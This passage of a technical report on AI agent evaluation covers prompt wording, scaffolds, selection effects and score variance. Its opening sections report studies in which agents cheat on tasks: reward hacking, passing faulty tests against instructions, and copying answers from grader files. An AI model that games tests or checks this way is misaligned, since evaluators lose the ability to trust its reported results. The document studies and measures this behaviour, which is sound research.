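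### Reminders to current agents

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents on ten kinds of general agent task, including mathematical research, coding and board games. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat in the tasks. Many of the prompts only implied that the agent should work honestly, for example by presenting the task as a job interview. The researchers then added one of two short reminders. The table shows average cheating scores across the ten categories.

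| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

The instruction "Don't cheat!" almost eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra, whereas a similar request made no difference in METR's 2025 comparison. The models and tasks both differed, so this doesn't show that newer models generally follow such rules better. Gemini's results suggest that they don't, since it cheated more often when reminded to do its own work. Almost all of that increase came from professional knowledge work, where its cheating rate rose from 40% to 100%.

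The reminders also changed which agent cheated least, from Muse Spark without a reminder to GPT-6 Astra with either one. If an evaluator counts cheating as failure, a two-word rule could help some models' scores much more than others'.

Each reminder is a single sentence, so part of its effect could come from its wording. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) guards against this by using three paraphrases at each of three levels of strictness, in games such as Wordle. All five models cheated less as the prompt went from giving only the game's rules, to telling the agent to follow them, to forbidding hacking, but the effect was smaller than the researchers had expected.

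Changing a sentence that doesn't mention cheating can affect cheating rates just as much. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced a sentence about beating the best chess algorithms with one about measuring the agent's "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%. Each agent played 20 games with each prompt. The researchers argue that the original sentence set an impossible goal and left the agent unsure what to do.

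*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction on coding tasks with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents (44%) cheated. The added statement only describes how grading works, so an evaluator could easily include it for clarity without expecting it to encourage cheating.

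### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How the evaluator treats cheating can affect scores even more than the prompt does. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

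METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave about 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the standard estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of what the model can do.

All three estimates come from the same evaluation data and differ only in how cheating was treated, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of wording. The interval for the 71-hour estimate is wide partly because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

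METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. If a clearer rule had led GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt those long tasks without cheating, METR would have had more usable data, and the three estimates would probably have been closer together.

### What to publish with the score

Readers need the exact rule the agent received to interpret a score from tasks like these. Reporting only that the agent was told not to cheat isn't enough, because the strict and loose prompts in ImpossibleBench both contained a prohibition. The surrounding text also matters, including any description of the grading and any option to stop and report a problem.

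The evaluator should also publish the cheating rate, along with the definition of cheating and the method for detecting it. Detection is unreliable on complex tasks. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in the SWE-bench transcripts, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it. A low published rate could mean that the agent rarely cheated or that the detector missed much of the cheating.

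Finally, readers need to know whether the evaluator counted cheating runs as successes, counted them as failures, or discarded them. Publishing the score under all three treatments, as METR did, shows how much the choice matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also sets a useful example by printing the full system prompt and reporting correct answers separately from exploits, so a run that copied the right answer from the grader's files counts as both.

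The best rule depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator measuring how well an agent can do the work should state clearly which methods are allowed and give the agent a way to report a broken task. But Phan and colleagues warn that tests with explicit prohibitions may underestimate cheating in ordinary use, where people rarely list every forbidden method. A low cheating rate under a strict rule is therefore weak evidence that the agent will work honestly without one.

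## How much of an elicitation gain comes from the prompt

Evaluators who want better results from a model often rewrite the system prompt, add tools and allow longer runs all at once, then report a single higher score. Anyone hoping to repeat the gain with another model needs to know which change produced it, because copying a prompt is much easier than rebuilding a scaffold.

### Two prompts in two scaffolds

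To find out what the prompt contributed, an evaluator has to test the old and new prompts in both the old and new scaffolds, which gives four scores. The model, the tasks and the budget for time, tokens and reasoning have to stay the same. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports scores of 55.1% at low reasoning effort and 65.4% at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. An evaluator who introduced a new scaffold and raised the effort setting at the same time could wrongly attribute those 10 points to the scaffold.

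The scores in this table are invented.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Effect of the new scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| New prompt | 24% | 44% | +20 |
| Effect of the new prompt (points) | +4 | +14 | |

The total gain is 24 points. If the evaluator changes the prompt first, the prompt adds 4 points and the scaffold adds 20. If the evaluator changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the prompt adds 14. The prompt's share of the gain is therefore either 17% or 58%, depending on the order of the changes, even though the four scores are the same.

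The difference comes from the interaction, which is 44 − 30 − 24 + 20 = 10 points. The agent gains those 10 points only when it has both the new prompt and the new scaffold, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders in which the changes could be made, assigns 9 points to the prompt and 15 to the scaffold. That split is a convention, and the four scores are more informative. They imply that the new prompt should add 14 points for someone who already uses the new scaffold, but only 4 for someone who has to keep the old one.

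An interaction can also be negative, especially when two changes fix the same fault. Suppose an agent scores 20% because it stops too early. Telling it to continue raises the score to 30%, removing its tool for stopping raises it to 32%, and doing both raises it to 33%. The prompt adds 10 points by itself but only 1 point once the tool is removed. Something like this could have happened in PaperBench, where IterativeAgent both changed the prompts and removed that tool. Fulcrum found the opposite, that the learnability statement and the handoff strengthened each other.

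Interactions are expensive to measure. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6, so the 10 points in the table could be due to chance. PaperBench estimates a cost of $8,000 per pass, so three passes for each of the four conditions would cost about $96,000.

Some prompts also can't be used unchanged in a different scaffold, because they explain tools that only one scaffold has. The evaluator then has to treat the sentences about those tools as part of the scaffold, vary the rest of the prompt, and publish which sentences were counted as scaffold.

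### What developers report about their own prompts

Developers often publish a prompt without reporting how much it changed the score. In its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), OpenAI claims a large gain from a few sentences in the prompt. Anthropic disclosed a prompt addition in its 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a longer one in the Opus 4.6 system card. METR mentioned its work on instructions in an August 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the changes in the table concern coding tasks.

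| Developer and model | Change | Reported effect | Scores with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Three reminders in the system prompt | "close to 20%" | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Explicit planning between tool calls | 4% | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Tool descriptions sent through a separate field, not pasted into the prompt | 2% | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two sentences about using tools and writing tests | None given | No |
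| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Those two sentences and two more about thoroughness | +0.56 points | Yes |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A few hours of revising the instructions | None given | No |

In its three reminders, OpenAI told GPT-4.1 to keep going until it had solved the problem, to read files instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call and reflect afterwards. The "close to 20%" refers to OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, and could mean either percentage points or a relative increase. OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% on this benchmark at launch. If the reminders brought the model to about 55%, it would have scored about 46% without them on the relative reading and about 35% on the percentage-point reading. The launch announcement uses "%abs" for gains in percentage points and the guide doesn't use this label, which slightly favours the relative reading.

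Either gain would be large for three short instructions. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers and, without the reminders, behaves in a way OpenAI describes as "chatbot-like". A model that replies with a diagnosis and waits for the user hasn't changed any code, so it fails the task. A reminder to continue fixes that. Newer models that already plan and persist would probably gain much less.

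Besides the reminders, the prompt behind OpenAI's highest GPT-4.1 score sets out an eight-step workflow, describes insufficient testing as the most common cause of failure, and mentions that hidden tests exist. It also states that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet, which resembles Fulcrum's claim that a near-perfect score was possible. OpenAI published no ablation of these parts. Subtracting the 4% for planning from the 20% doesn't give the value of the other two reminders either, because reminders can interact with one another, as prompts and scaffolds do.

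One evaluator might count the 2% gain from moving the tool descriptions as a prompt change and another as a scaffold change. The model gets much the same information, but in the format OpenAI used when training it to call tools. OpenAI's later *GPT-5 prompting guide* credits "significant gains" to prompting practices and OpenAI's own tools together, so it doesn't show how much came from the prompt.

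Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 are the nearest thing to a published ablation. The model averaged 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified without the extra sentences and 81.4% with them, a difference of about three tasks out of 500. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with the shorter addition, and Anthropic gave no score without it. Sonnet 4.5 may have gained more than Opus 4.6 did, because the older model may have needed more prompting to write tests.

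A half-point difference can still change a ranking. The Opus 4.6 system card lists Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, which puts Opus 4.6 slightly behind Opus 4.5 without the added sentences and slightly ahead with them. The same table lists Opus 4.6's score without a prompt addition beside Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, which depended on one.

Anthropic gained more from extra computation. It had Sonnet 4.5 make several attempts at each task, discarded those that failed the visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%. If Anthropic had reported only the combined effect of the selection procedure and the prompt addition, readers could easily have attributed those 4.8 points to the prompt.

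For τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench, Anthropic added text to the agent's prompt to address mistakes Claude was known to make with the standard prompt. It also changed the test itself by altering the simulated customer's instructions in the telecom tasks, to keep the customer from ending the conversation incorrectly. Anthropic published no scores without these changes.

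METR spent its few hours mainly on instructions to test the code and submit it correctly through version control, and it published the final prompt. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. The study had only 18 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval was 19 points either way, and comparing the first and last drafts of the prompt would have missed anything but a very large effect. METR also wrote that it had not done substantial elicitation on the scaffold, and that project-specific prompts with good examples might produce code closer to what maintainers would accept.

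### Thirty-five releases with one fixed model

Scaffolds in everyday use change much faster than benchmark scaffolds. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how these changes affect scores. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, hosted on their own server. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt.

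The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. It showed no significant trend over time (rank correlation with release order of 0.21, p = 0.23), and one of the earliest releases achieved the 39%. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

Some of the 16-point range is luck, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The two runs agreed on whether a task was solved 87.7% of the time, so they disagreed 12.3% of the time. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.06. The standard error of a score averaged over two runs on 50 tasks is then about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically be about 10 points apart by chance alone.

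The observed range is wider than that, so some releases probably were better than others. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far in ruling out chance as an explanation for the fluctuations. They rely on tests that found no significant difference between the first and second runs as a whole. Those tests would detect whether one set of runs was consistently better than the other, but they can't show that any single release's score is precise.

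The study includes little information about prompts on their own. The text sent at the start of each task (including the system prompt, tool descriptions and task) grew by about 8% between the first five releases and the last five. The task text didn't change, so the growth came from the scaffold. Agents also took 18% more turns. Each turn resends the whole conversation, so the longer prompt and the extra turns both increased the number of tokens.

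Solving rates didn't improve as the prompt grew, but the tools changed too, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other. The ten-minute limit may also have penalised slower releases that would have succeeded with more time.

Individual releases are just as hard to interpret. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33% and token use more than doubled. The developers had rebuilt how the program streams its input and output, added support for other languages to the system prompt and the interface, and removed a prompt completion feature. A reader can't tell which of these changes mattered, or whether any did. A 7-point rise is about two standard errors for a single comparison, and among 34 such transitions, one rise of that size could appear by chance.

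### A new scaffold for machine learning research

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) compared two scaffolds on tasks much closer to ML research. Each of the benchmark's 48 tasks gives an agent a published paper, its code and its dataset. The agent has to beat the paper's reported result, and any valid improvement counts as a success.

The Modular scaffold, adapted from the one METR used for RE-Bench, has the model work through the task with tools. The researchers' own scaffold, ARG, explores a tree of solutions. It follows several promising branches, analyses failures and selects which parts of its record to show the model. The table shows success rates per run, with four runs per task at six hours and two at twelve.

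| Model | Time limit | Modular | ARG | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | +24.5 |
| GPT-5 | 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | +33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | -3.1 |

GPT-5's gain is too large and consistent to be chance variation in a few runs, and it didn't come from using more of the budget. At six hours, GPT-5 used slightly fewer tokens in ARG than in Modular (10.3 million against 11.2 million) and finished sooner. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same limit in both but used 9.0 million tokens per run in ARG and 1.1 million in Modular, so its 5.7-point gain came with about eight times as many tokens.

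Cheating explains little of the difference for GPT-5. The benchmark's checks flagged 10.9% of its six-hour runs in Modular and none in ARG. Even if every flagged run had counted as a success, Modular would have reached only about 20%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the checks flagged a third of the six-hour runs in Modular, so the result could reverse depending on how those runs are counted.

None of this shows how much the prompt contributed, because Moukpe and colleagues changed the search method, memory and failure handling together and acknowledge that they ran no ablation. They also built both the benchmark and the ARG scaffold, and chose ARG's iteration limits, debugging depth and time limits to suit the tasks. They may have understood ARG better than the scaffold they compared it with. Both models are now more than a year old.

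The AIRA study came closer to separating the effect of the prompt text from that of the program. Replacing AIDE's prompts, with the search method and model unchanged, raised the medal rate by almost 6 points. This comparison fills one column of the two-by-two table. It suggests that prompts can contribute several points on ML engineering tasks. The gain can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 24.5-point gain, which comes from a different benchmark, model and pair of scaffolds.

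### Choosing the best of several prompts

Even when the scaffold is held fixed, some or all of the gain from a new prompt can be luck. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the best score will usually pick one whose runs happened to go unusually well, which inflates the reported score. This is called the selection effect.

Suppose that *k* prompts all have the same true score *μ*. The evaluator observes *μ* + *sZ* for each one, where *s* is the standard error and *Z* is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The best observed score is *μ* plus *s* times the largest of the *k* draws, so on average it exceeds the winning prompt's true score by *s* times the expected value of that largest draw.

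| Prompts tried | Expected maximum | Apparent gain if *s* = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

With ten equally good prompts, the evaluator would still expect to report a gain of about 4.6 points. A hundred prompts would add only about 3 points to that. More runs per prompt would reduce this spurious gain, and four times as many would halve every figure in the last column.

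On PaperBench, o1 averaged about 13% over three passes with identical instructions, with a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. Three passes give only a rough estimate of the spread, but if that estimate is right, the best of ten equally good prompts, each run once, would score about 2.7 points above o1's true average by chance. An evaluator could report that as a 20% relative improvement.

Prompts usually differ somewhat, so the best prompt's lead is partly real and partly luck. If the true scores of ten prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. The best of the ten will then appear about 5.5 points better than average, but only 4/13 of that lead, or about 1.7 points, is likely to remain in new runs. Trying several prompts was worthwhile in this example, but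 the reported gain is about three times the real one.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's result for Opus 4.6. An average over 25 trials of 500 tasks, at a success rate of about 81%, has a run-to-run standard error of at most 0.35 points. If Anthropic had tried ten additions to the prompt that had no real effect, with 25 trials each, the best could have appeared to raise the score by up to half a point, nearly the gain Anthropic reported. Anthropic published the text that scored best but not the number of alternatives it tried. The prompt OpenAI published for GPT-4.1 is also the one that achieved its highest score.

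Selection can also happen within a single run. ARG tries many solutions and keeps the promising ones, and agents in DeltaML-Bench can check their scores as they work. If those checks use the same data as the final score, trying more solutions gives an agent more chances to beat a published result narrowly by luck. But ARG also raised GPT-5's average improvement over the published results from 2.6% to 10.3% at six hours, so narrow, lucky wins probably don't explain most of its gain.

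Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) show in *One prompt is not enough* how prompt selection can affect a leaderboard. They tested six embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 prompts for each. Embedding models convert text into numbers for search and comparison, and are not agents. Bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it had its best prompts and the others had their worst. An ordinary leaderboard would not allow that second arrangement, but a company comparing its own model with competitors controls every prompt.

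Most of the models' published scores were above the median score across the prompts Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried. They point out that a developer could arrive at such a score without dishonesty, by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development.

Automatic prompt optimisers make selection easier to overlook. Many of these programs generate candidate prompts, score them on sample tasks and use the best ones to write more, so the final prompt may be the highest scorer among hundreds. Thorough scoring takes a lot of compute on ML engineering tasks. One pass through MLE-bench Lite takes 528 GPU hours, so testing 100 candidates once each would take 52,800. Anyone running an optimiser on such tasks will be tempted to use fewer tasks or shorter runs, which increases the standard error and therefore how much selection inflates the winning prompt's score.

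### Testing the chosen prompt on other tasks

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another. Before any tuning, the evaluator sets aside some tasks at random, then drafts, tests and chooses prompts using only the remaining development tasks. The evaluator then runs the chosen and original prompts the same number of times on the held-out tasks and reports the difference in scores. Luck helped the chosen prompt win on the development tasks, but it is equally likely to favor either prompt on the held-out tasks.

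Rerunning the winning prompt on the development tasks is a weaker remedy, because it corrects for lucky runs but not for the prompt's fit to those tasks. For example, AIRA's agents failed on two text normalisation competitions when they used the language model T5. A prompt that warned against T5 would keep scoring well on those two competitions however many times the evaluator repeated them, but it might not help on other tasks.

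For MLE-bench, an evaluator could tune a prompt on 25 randomly chosen competitions and report results on the other 50. Holding out those 50 protects against selection bias only if they play no part in choosing the prompt. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result, revises the prompt and tests it on the same 50, those competitions have become development tasks.

RE-Bench's seven environments are too few to divide into separate tuning and test sets. An evaluator could instead tune the prompt on six, test it on the seventh, and repeat until each environment has been the test once. This requires seven rounds of tuning and may produce seven different prompts, so the average result measures how well the tuning method works, not the quality of any one prompt. Tuning on similar tasks from another source takes less work and leaves all seven environments for the final comparison.

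## Measuring score variance across instruction variants

A test on held-out tasks gives a fair score for one chosen prompt, but it doesn't show how much the score would have changed if the evaluator had worded the prompt differently. To measure that, the evaluator has to run several instruction variants and separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

### What makes one score differ from another

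A standard statistical model treats the score of each run as a sum:

score = average + task effect + variant effect + task-by-variant interaction + run effect

Suppose an agent wins medals in 45% of its runs across a set of Kaggle competitions, and a medal counts as 100 points and no medal as 0. One competition is easy, which raises its expected score by 30 points. One version of the instructions lowers expected scores by 3 points on every competition and by another 5 on this one, perhaps because it suggests a method that works badly on this dataset. The expected score for this competition with these instructions is 45 + 30 − 3 − 5 = 67, or a 67% chance of a medal. The run effect, which is the actual score minus the expected score, is +33 if the agent wins a medal and −67 if it doesn't.

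Now suppose an evaluator runs *T* tasks with *V* variants, makes *R* runs for each combination, and averages all the scores. The variants are a random draw from the versions the evaluator would accept, and the evaluator wants to know the average score on these same *T* tasks. The variance of the measured average is

σ²_V / *V* + σ²_TV / (*TV*) + σ²_E / (*TVR*)

where σ_V is the standard deviation of the variant effects, σ_TV that of the interactions and σ_E that of the run effects. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

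The variant term, σ²_V / *V*, shrinks only when the evaluator adds variants. If a system prompt lowers the agent's score by 3 points, it does so in every run, so adding runs with that prompt doesn't average out the effect.

The interaction term, σ²_TV / (*TV*), shrinks with more tasks or more variants, because a phrase that hurts on one task may help on another. For example, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models on single-turn questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, using 100 prompt templates. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart for most models. Averaged over all subjects, the differences were fairly small, and the same model came first with every template.

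The run term, σ²_E / (*TVR*), depends on the total number of runs, no matter how the evaluator divides them. σ_E is an average over tasks, and the variation between runs can differ greatly from task to task. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 under the same configuration on each of six scientific ML benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, the agent's improvements were all between 44.3% and 47.6%. On PFDelta, a large gain depended on finding a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective, which the agent did in only two of the four runs.

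Task effects don't appear in the formula because the set of tasks is fixed. An easy task is equally easy each time the evaluator repeats the benchmark.

The variant term matters most for text that all the tasks share. For example, an unlucky sentence in MLE-bench's general instruction file can affect scores across the whole benchmark. If the evaluator instead paraphrases each competition's description separately, the effects of lucky and unlucky paraphrases partly cancel out across competitions, so wording adds much less uncertainty to the average score.

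### Dividing 220 runs among prompts

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 22 tasks scored from 0 to 100 and a budget of 220 runs. MLE-bench Lite also has 22 tasks, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues used 220 runs per condition. In this example, the standard deviation is 35 points for run effects and 3 points for variant effects, with no interaction. A run-level standard deviation of 35 is large but realistic, since a score that can only be 0 or 100, such as a medal, can have a standard deviation of up to 50.

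| Variants | Runs per task and variant | Total runs | Variant term | Run term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 220 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 220 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 220 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,200 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Dividing the same 220 runs among five prompts instead of using one reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 2.7 points without using more compute. Ten times as many runs of one prompt would reduce it only to 3.1, and no number of runs could bring it below 3. On MLE-bench Lite, at 24 GPU hours per run, the extra runs would take 47,520 GPU hours.

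An interaction strengthens the case for using more variants. If the interactions have a standard deviation of 10 points, using five variants instead of one reduces the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.9.

For a fixed number of runs, an evaluator gets the most precise average by running each variant once per task, as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) shows for variants of coding tasks. But the evaluator then can't distinguish an interaction between variant and task from run noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason. In the example, running five variants twice instead of ten variants once makes the average only 0.2 points less precise and lets the evaluator estimate the noise directly.

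These standard errors apply only to the benchmark's 22 tasks. A claim about ML engineering in general must also account for the choice of tasks. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the extra variance term for single-turn benchmarks as the variance between tasks divided by the number of tasks. If the tasks' average scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, this adds 35²/22, or about 56, to the variance, and the standard error with five variants rises from 2.7 to 7.9 points. More runs don't reduce this term. It may be even larger relative to run noise on other benchmarks, because *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark, meaning most of the variance in scores was between problems rather than between repeated attempts at the same problem.

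### Comparing two models

When two models receive the same variants, wording changes the difference between their scores only if it helps or hurts one model more than the other.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated this interaction from 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It counted each scaffold as a prompt variant. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Even with unlimited runs, the gap between two models would therefore vary from scaffold to scaffold with a standard deviation of about 5 points (3.5 × √2).

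The leaderboard's published intervals, which include only variation between repeated runs, do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. Some of the extra width comes from the choice of tasks, and scaffolds differ in more than their text, so 3.5 points is probably too high an estimate for wording alone.

When a language model grades a benchmark, the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt also contribute to score variance. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but another 12.4% came from wording that affected some judges' verdicts more than others'. An evaluator who varied only the agent's instructions on PaperBench would miss the variance that comes from the judge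 and its prompt.

### When the spread is only noise

An evaluator can also see an effect of wording where there is none. Suppose the 220 runs are split among five variants, 44 runs each, and the average scores are 40, 43, 45, 47 and 50. Switching from the worst variant to the best seems to add 10 points.

These five averages have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Run effects have a standard deviation of 35 points, so an average of 44 runs has a standard error of 35/√44, or 5.3 points. Five copies of the same prompt would typically differ more than these five prompts did, with about 12 points between their best and worst averages.

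To estimate the between-variant variance, the evaluator takes the variance observed between the averages and subtracts the variance expected from run noise. Here that gives 14.5 − 27.8 = −13.3. A true variance can't be negative, so evaluators usually report an estimate of zero.

Wording could still affect scores. Five averages this noisy are also compatible with a standard deviation of about 7 points between variant effects, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

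Measuring a small wording effect takes far more runs than averaging over it. The evaluator would need about 136 runs per variant, or 680 for five variants, to get a standard error of 3 points in each variant's average. Even with that many runs, if the variant effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, a standard test would detect them only about a third of the time, because five variants are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

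In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 τ-bench tasks by as much as 26.7 points. The noise in a single trial was 13.3 points, so the paper presents this spread as an estimate and doesn't test it for significance.

Larger benchmarks are less noisy but still need repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked for each task. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the study found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each task, and a 1-point gain about 36. An evaluator who expects paraphrases to change a score by a point or two should plan for a similar number of runs.

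### The prompt robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues express an agent's sensitivity to paraphrasing as a single number:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original text, 1)

An agent that falls from 50% to 40% gets 0.8. One that rises from 50% to 60% gets 1, the same as one that stays at 50%, even though the wording also changed its score by 10 points. The cap makes some sense for a user who only worries about drops in score, but it also hides faulty paraphrases that make a task easier, such as the one that named Paris.

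The cap also biases the measure downwards. If paraphrasing has no effect, run noise will push the uncapped ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap reduces every ratio above 1 to 1, so the average falls below 1 and an agent whose scores don't depend on wording looks slightly fragile.

The size of this bias depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each original task five times and wrote five paraphrases of it. If the agent attempted each paraphrase once, the original and paraphrased accuracies would each come from 130 attempts on τ-bench and 825 on GAIA. For an agent with 60% accuracy and the 35-point run effects from the earlier example, noise alone would give an average ratio of about 0.97 on τ-bench and 0.99 on GAIA. The noise may have been smaller, because they set the temperature to zero where they could. The bias is too small to explain the pronounced drops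 they found on GAIA, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with ratios of 0.96 and 0.98.

A ratio also treats a fall from 80% to 72% the same as a fall from 20% to 18%, since both give 0.9. Because it uses total accuracy, losses on some tasks can cancel gains on others. Reporting the signed difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval and the results for each task, would avoid these problems.

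### Choosing a summary of several prompts

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of the scores depends on who will use it. The table applies their measures to the five averages above and also reports the worst score.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of the variants' scores | 45 | Comparing models without favouring one prompt |
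| Best | Highest score | 50 | A developer who will choose one prompt and keep it |
| Worst | Lowest score | 40 | A product whose users write their own prompts |
| Saturation | 100 − (best − average) | 95 | Seeing how much an ordinary prompt loses |
| Combined score | Best × saturation / 100 | 47.5 | Choosing a model for many different applications |

The choice between reporting a model's best score and its average can matter a great deal. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B, a small open model, tied for first place with a best score of 74%, but its average over all the paraphrases was 17%.

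Because of the selection effect, run noise distorts the best and worst scores much more than the average. If all five prompts in the example had a true score of 45, the best observed average would typically be about 51 and the worst about 39. Saturation and the combined score both depend on the best score, so run noise distorts them too.

Extremes also depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries, since a longer list is likely to include a worse prompt. Polo and colleagues use quantiles instead. They treat the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user new to writing prompts might get.

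Their method, PromptEval, estimates these quantiles without running every prompt template on every question. In its simplest form, it gives each template a quality *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)). The evaluator tests a small sample of template-question combinations in which each template appears about equally often, as does each question. The fitted model then predicts the results for the rest. Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution over 100 or more templates with the equivalent of two to four ordinary evaluations. The median was easy to estimate, but the extreme quantiles needed more data.

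The balanced sample would also suit ML research tasks, because it covers many variants with few runs. An evaluator could use it to estimate the average score, but should not trust its estimate of the 5% quantile. PromptEval records one answer for each combination of template and question, whereas an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same instructions. With 22 tasks and 100 variants, a budget of 220 runs gives each variant about two runs, which is too few to estimate any one variant's score well.

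Someone comparing models may care less about the scores than about whether the order changes. Mizrahi and colleagues measure this with Kendall's *W*, which treats each prompt as a judge that ranks the models. For *m* prompts and *n* models,

*W* = 12 Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

where *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks over all the prompts and *R̄* is the average of these sums. A value of 1 means that every prompt gives the same order, and values near 0 mean that the orders have little in common. Across the tasks in their study, *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.91.

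*W* can be high even when the order of the top models depends on the prompt. Suppose model A beats model B with three of five prompts, B beats A with the other two, and C always comes last. The rank sums are 7, 8 and 15, so *W* is 0.76, mostly because C is always last, even though the choice of prompt decides whether A or B wins. Repeated runs of one prompt can also rank models differently, so an evaluator needs the value of *W* for repeated runs of the same prompt as a comparison.

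### Writing and checking variants

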